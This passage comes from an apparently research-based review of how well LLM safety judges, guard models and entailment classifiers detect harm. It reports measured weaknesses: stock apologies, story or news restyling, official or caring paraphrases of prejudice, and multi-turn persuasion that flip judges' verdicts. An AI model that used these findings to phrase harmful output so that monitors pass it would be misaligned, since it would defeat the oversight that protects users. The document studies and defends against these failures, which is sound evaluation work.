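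| PJB-2K | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 27.7% | 28.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that the judge caught 97.9% of the dangerous advice in SafeText but also raised many false alarms. If a chatbot gave 1,000 pieces of advice and five were dangerous, a judge with these rates would probably catch all five, but it would also flag about 650 of the safe ones.

PJB-2K is the hardest set because no single word shows whether an instruction is dangerous. Each instruction places an object somewhere, and only the combination of object and place can make it dangerous. For example, a metal spoon is safe in a drawer and a ceramic bowl is safe in a microwave, but a metal spoon is unsafe in a microwave. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe instructions, and a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. The same kind of classifier was right 79.8% of the time on SafeAgentBench,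 so a good score there requires little knowledge of physics.

None of the judges did much better than chance on PJB-2K. Each judge's average accuracy across safe and unsafe instructions was between 50% and 58%. The 72-billion-parameter judge was no better than the 3-billion one. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the closest in size to an entailment classifier, flagged safe and dangerous instructions equally often. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably do better, particularly if they could reason before answering.

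Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B. It caught 69.0% of the dangers in PJB-2K with a false-alarm rate of 34.9%, for an average accuracy of 67%, compared with 58% for the model's own verdicts. So the activations contain some information about the danger that the model's answers don't reflect. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on thousands of similar instructions. Still, the result suggests that training an entailment model on labelled examples of dangerous advice might improve detection more than rewording the hypothesis.

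Detection also depends heavily on the type of danger. Llama Guard 3-1B caught nothing on SafeAgentBench, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) it caught 98.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical questions and flagged only 7.4% of 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation model flagged only 0.2% of the ordinary questions but caught only 46.0% of the risky ones, missing many that were indirect or used clinical language. The medical test used questions from users rather than advice from a chatbot, so a guard that recognises a risky question might still pass a calm but wrong answer to it.

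### Do current models notice hidden dangers?

A judge built on a language model is limited by that model's knowledge and ability to detect problems, so tests of the models' own advice and plans are also relevant. In *HelpBench* (2026), which covers privacy, safety and security, about one in ten responses from leading models contained problematic or even harmful advice.

Making models larger doesn't seem to fix this on its own. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares 18 open models on robot planning. Their ability to produce a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose substantially with size, while their safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary models that reason before answering reached 71 to 81%, but open reasoning models stayed below 57%.

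Tests that combine text with images give similar results, although some errors occur because the model misreads the image. Gemini 3 Pro missed the hazard in 29.7% of cases in *OOD-MMSafe* (2026). In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), the best of 18 models responded safely to 57.2% of unsafe everyday queries.

In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), the most common error was that a model ignored a hazard during a household task, even though it had identified the same hazard when asked about it directly. A separate judge that is asked directly about danger could therefore catch some of the mistakes a model makes while trying to be helpful.

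## Apologies, disclaimers and style in tests of larger safety judges

Large language models now do much of the moderation and evaluation that small classifiers used to do. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) name LLM judges and reward models (trained to score replies) as the two dominant kinds of automatic evaluator. Developers use them to score safety benchmarks and filter replies in live products.

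This section covers larger safety judges, not NLI classifiers. They are relevant here because researchers have changed the tone of replies while keeping the content the same, and counted how often the judge's verdict changed (a "verdict flip").

### An apology in front of an unchanged reply

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about toxicity, misinformation, self-harm and sexual content, including child abuse. The researchers collected chatbots' replies and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. For each pair, the judge chose the safer reply or declared a tie.

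Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then made changes that should have no bearing on safety, which they call artifacts, and measured the effect in two ways:

- Tie detection. The judge compares a reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the percentage it loses. If a judge prefers the altered copy 70% of the time and the original 10% of the time, the score is +60.
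- Winrate shift. The judge compares replies from two chatbots, before and after the researchers alter all of one chatbot's replies. The score is the change in that chatbot's share of wins, in percentage points.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 11 judges. A positive score for reply order means the judge favoured whichever reply came first.

| Artifact | Tie detection | Winrate shift |
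|---|---|---|
| Apology added at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Order of the two replies swapped | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |
| Fake source added | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Longer wording with the same meaning | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Friendly offer of further help at the end | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

The apology had the largest effect on tie detection. Nine judges scored between +39 and +97, so they usually rated the apologetic copy as safer. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2, while the smaller Command R scored −49, so it tended to rate the apologetic copy as less safe. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 98%, but the highest figure in its results table is 97, for GPT-4 Turbo.

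The two copies are identical except for the apology, so even a very slight preference for apologies can decide nearly every comparison. A score of +97 therefore doesn't mean that an apology would get 97% of harmful replies past the judge. In the more realistic winrate test, the apology moved the result by at most 15 points, less than the order of the replies did. Neither test measures missed harm, because the judge only compares replies and never has to label one unsafe.

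The apology was a stock refusal: the chatbot apologised and said that it couldn't respond, then gave the full reply anyway. The friendly offer at the end was polite but didn't refuse anything, and it had little effect on most judges. This suggests that the judges reacted more to signs of refusal than to politeness, although the different positions of the two additions may also have mattered.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that chatbots commonly apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies and safe replies tend to occur together. A judge that had learned only this correlation could still agree with human labels much of the time. In their results, agreement with human annotators did not predict robustness. Command R Plus agreed with the annotators on 62% of pairs, the joint lowest. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, 71%, but scored +66 for apologies in tie detection.

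They also combined three judges with differing biases into a jury that decides by majority vote. This reduced the effects considerably, but apologies and reply order still influenced the jury's decisions.

They also suggest asking narrower questions as a possible remedy, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. Such a question is very close to the hypothesis of an entailment judge. But they didn't test this, and they recommend it because it uses the correlations a judge has learned, so it wouldn't necessarily improve the judge's understanding of harm.

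### Rewriting the whole reply

Rewriting a reply in another style is a closer match for courteous prejudice than adding an apology, because it changes the harmful words themselves. Eiras and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a formal news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the change of style rarely affected whether a reply was harmful. Four open safety judges then labelled each reply separately, as an entailment judge would.

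| Judge | Missed harm: original | News | Story | False alarms: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The storytelling style raised the rate of missed harm by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. The paper's text gives 12 for WildGuard, but that is the final rate, not the increase. Each rate comes from 50 replies, so WildGuard missed only five more. Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy by one or two replies out of 100, which is too few to mean much.

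Of the three styles, the formal news report is probably the closest to polite writing. It doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses, from 6 replies to 12, but added at most one miss for any other judge.

The same three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change was greater leniency towards all stories, harmful or not. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in judges that rate the relevance of recommended items. How politely the prompt addressed the judge affected its strictness more than its ability to tell good items from bad, and most of the eight judges changed little.

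If a style only makes a judge more lenient, an operator can compensate by lowering the score needed to flag a text. But real traffic mixes styles, and a threshold set for stories would cause extra false alarms on plain text.

### Guard models and paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested paraphrases on small and large versions of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They had a language model reword sentences from ToxiGen, the machine-written hate dataset, several times each. Each model gave every version a probability of being safe, with 0.5 as the threshold. Their label flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase falls on the other side of that threshold.

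Fewer than 1% of the original texts that the guards confidently rated safe had such a paraphrase, compared with 36% to 75% of those they confidently rated unsafe. Rewording therefore seems far more likely to hide harm than to create a false alarm.

Those high figures should be discounted somewhat, though. The measure counts a text if any of its paraphrases flips the verdict, so it rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, a set of ten would contain at least one flip 40% of the time. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the guards confidently labelled very few texts unsafe. The model that checked whether paraphrases kept the original meaning was also unreliable. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the researchers' threshold, although they could raise this share by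 keeping only its most confident answers.

Some of their examples come closer to a matched test of tone than anything else in this section. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a safety score of 0.02 to a blunt sentence telling people to go back to their own country, and 0.50 to a version in official language saying that they must return to their national jurisdictions. A call to keep people with intellectual disabilities apart from society scored 0.26. A paraphrase that presented this as a recommendation for their own protection and everyone's benefit scored 0.87, which counts as safe.

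In both pairs, the guard gave the more official wording the higher safety score. But these are selected examples, and the second rewrite also adds a reason that the original lacks. In a third example, a refusal containing "I am sorry" scored 0.98, and one without an apology scored 0.41. The second refusal also contained the word "unsafe", which may explain its low score better than the missing apology does.

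Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores. For each set, they chose a target score and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Here $p_i$ is the safety score of paraphrase $i$, $\hat{p}$ is the target and $n$ is the number of paraphrases. Using the mean score as the target reduced flips but lowered accuracy, because it pushed scores upwards and made the guards classify more texts as safe. The researchers got better results with a target that depends on the spread of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which stays close to the less safe majority.

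With this method, average flip rates fell by 45 to 81%, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose for five of the six guards. For the statement about people with intellectual disabilities, Llama Guard's score fell to 0.09 for the original wording and 0.25 for the caring version, so it labelled both unsafe.

The training carried over only partly to four styles new to the guards, including legal language. All six guards flipped fewer of their confident "unsafe" labels. But the larger Llama Guard and Granite Guardian models flipped more of their confident "safe" labels, which would mean more false alarms.

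### How much of a flip rate is noise?

Some judges change their verdict even when the text stays the same, so a flip rate needs a baseline. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, provides one for nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It defines the wiggle rate as the share of items on which a judge departs from its first verdict.

The Meta researchers tested the judges with changes that carry no information. They deliberately avoided rewording the texts, because a small change of wording can justify a different policy verdict. On 100 contestable ToxiGen items, the judges' toxic-or-benign verdicts changed 5.1% of the time when the researchers repeated the question, 8.3% when they added a random string that the judge was told to ignore, and 2.8% when they swapped the order of two arguments. If a polite rewrite changed 5% of verdicts on similar items, it would therefore have no more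 effect than repeating the question. These rates would probably be lower on clear-cut texts.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) subtract a baseline of this kind. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They used six English rewordings of the user's request, one of them long and polite, and a placebo that changed only the spacing.

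Averaged over the rewordings, no general-purpose guard's verdicts flipped more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. Among guards built for agents, the most sensitive one exceeded its placebo rate by 3.5 points. Polite wording lowered one small guard's false-alarm rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0, but did not significantly change how many attacks either guard missed.

This is reassuring about politeness in the surrounding conversation, but it is weaker evidence about harm that is itself politely phrased. The researchers reworded the request but left the action the guard was judging unchanged. The most accurate guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when they removed the request, so its stability doesn't show that it can recognise politely phrased harm.

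### Telling a judge to ignore tone

Zhou and colleagues found that some judges change their verdict when only the framing changes, while others hardly change theirs. They also found that telling judges to grade only the content helps.

Some operators, however, want a judge to take tone into account. A toxicity scale reproduced in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reserves its best grade for replies in a "polite, factual, and professional tone". It places implicit prejudice two grades lower, together with clumsy or impolite language. A courteous but prejudiced reply fits parts of both descriptions, so if the judge gives it a good grade, the scale may be at fault. Before measuring verdict flips, an operator therefore has to decide whether rudeness itself counts as harm.

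An instruction also helps only if the judge can apply it. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models written safety rules and asked them to list every rule broken in each of 1,000 conversations. The rules were independent at the first of three levels. The second level added exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrote the policy using invented concepts. GPT-5.5, the best model on average, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels, respectively.

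Exact matching is a strict standard. The first-level policies contain about 16 rules each. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 52% of cases, so an exact-match score of 54.0% is compatible with quite reliable judgement of individual rules. The results for exceptions and unfamiliar concepts are much weaker, though newer models may do better.

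Some models improved greatly when they judged one rule at a time, as an entailment judge does. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, exact matches at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 gained far less on average. DynaGuard, a small guard with 8 billion parameters, still matched only 6.5% of first-level cases when judging one rule at a time. The researchers also gathered the relevant context for each rule in advance, which may explain part of the improvement.

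Zhang and colleagues found that a common error on independent rules was matching keywords without checking who made a claim or whether the chatbot had rejected it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements the chatbot had only quoted or denied as the chatbot's own. The bart-large-mnli judge made a similar mistake when it flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it.

### Would an entailment classifier react in the same way?

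The apology effect is the least likely to transfer to entailment classifiers. If LLM judges favour apologies because chatbots apologise when they refuse, a model that wasn't trained on such refusals should not share the preference. SNLI and MNLI have no safe or unsafe labels, and bart-large-mnli dates from 2020, before chatbot refusals were common. Newer encoders may have been pretrained on more refusals, but ordinary NLI training would still do little to teach a classifier built on one to treat an apology as evidence of safety.

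An entailment judge's design should also protect it from some of these effects. It scores each text separately, so it can't favour the first of two replies, and a small preference can't decide a near-tie. Nobody can argue it out of a verdict, whereas in *Jagged Judges*, another language model changed 69% of the toxicity verdicts through up to ten turns of persuasion. An entailment model also normally gives the same text the same scores every time, so researchers would have almost no random changes in verdict to subtract.

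Other evidence suggests that entailment classifiers could be more sensitive to apologies than any of these judges, because they are far smaller. In four of the five families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, an apology shifted the winrate more for the smaller model than for the larger one, though the two GPT-4o models were about equally affected.

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) reports that NLI models are also inconsistent on their own task, giving different labels to sentences with the same meaning. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the method, which rewords the hypothesis in pairs that the model had labelled correctly. A harm judge keeps its hypothesis fixed, so this result is evidence of general fragility but doesn't directly measure the effect of a polite premise.

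An operator can't tell an ordinary entailment model to ignore tone. The closest substitute is to write a hypothesis about content, such as "The writer wants this group kept apart from other people", but small changes to a hypothesis can have unpredictable effects.

Rewording a harmful statement in official or caring language is a greater concern for entailment classifiers than adding an apology, because the likely cause of the misses applies to them as well as to the larger safety judges. Any model that relies on hostile words to detect harm loses that evidence when official language replaces them. Llama Guard 3 8B was trained specifically to recognise unsafe text, yet it scored a prejudiced statement as much safer when it was reworded to sound caring. An entailment model without that training has no obvious advantage, unless its hypothesis names the idea being expressed.

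The size of the effect is unknown, and it may depend on how the operator handles the neutral score. If polite wording moved probability from entailment to neutral, a rule that counts neutral as a pass would be more likely to miss the harm than one that ignores the neutral score. Pinneri and Louizos's training method needs no human labels, so researchers could also try it on an entailment judge, using polite and hostile versions of the same premise.
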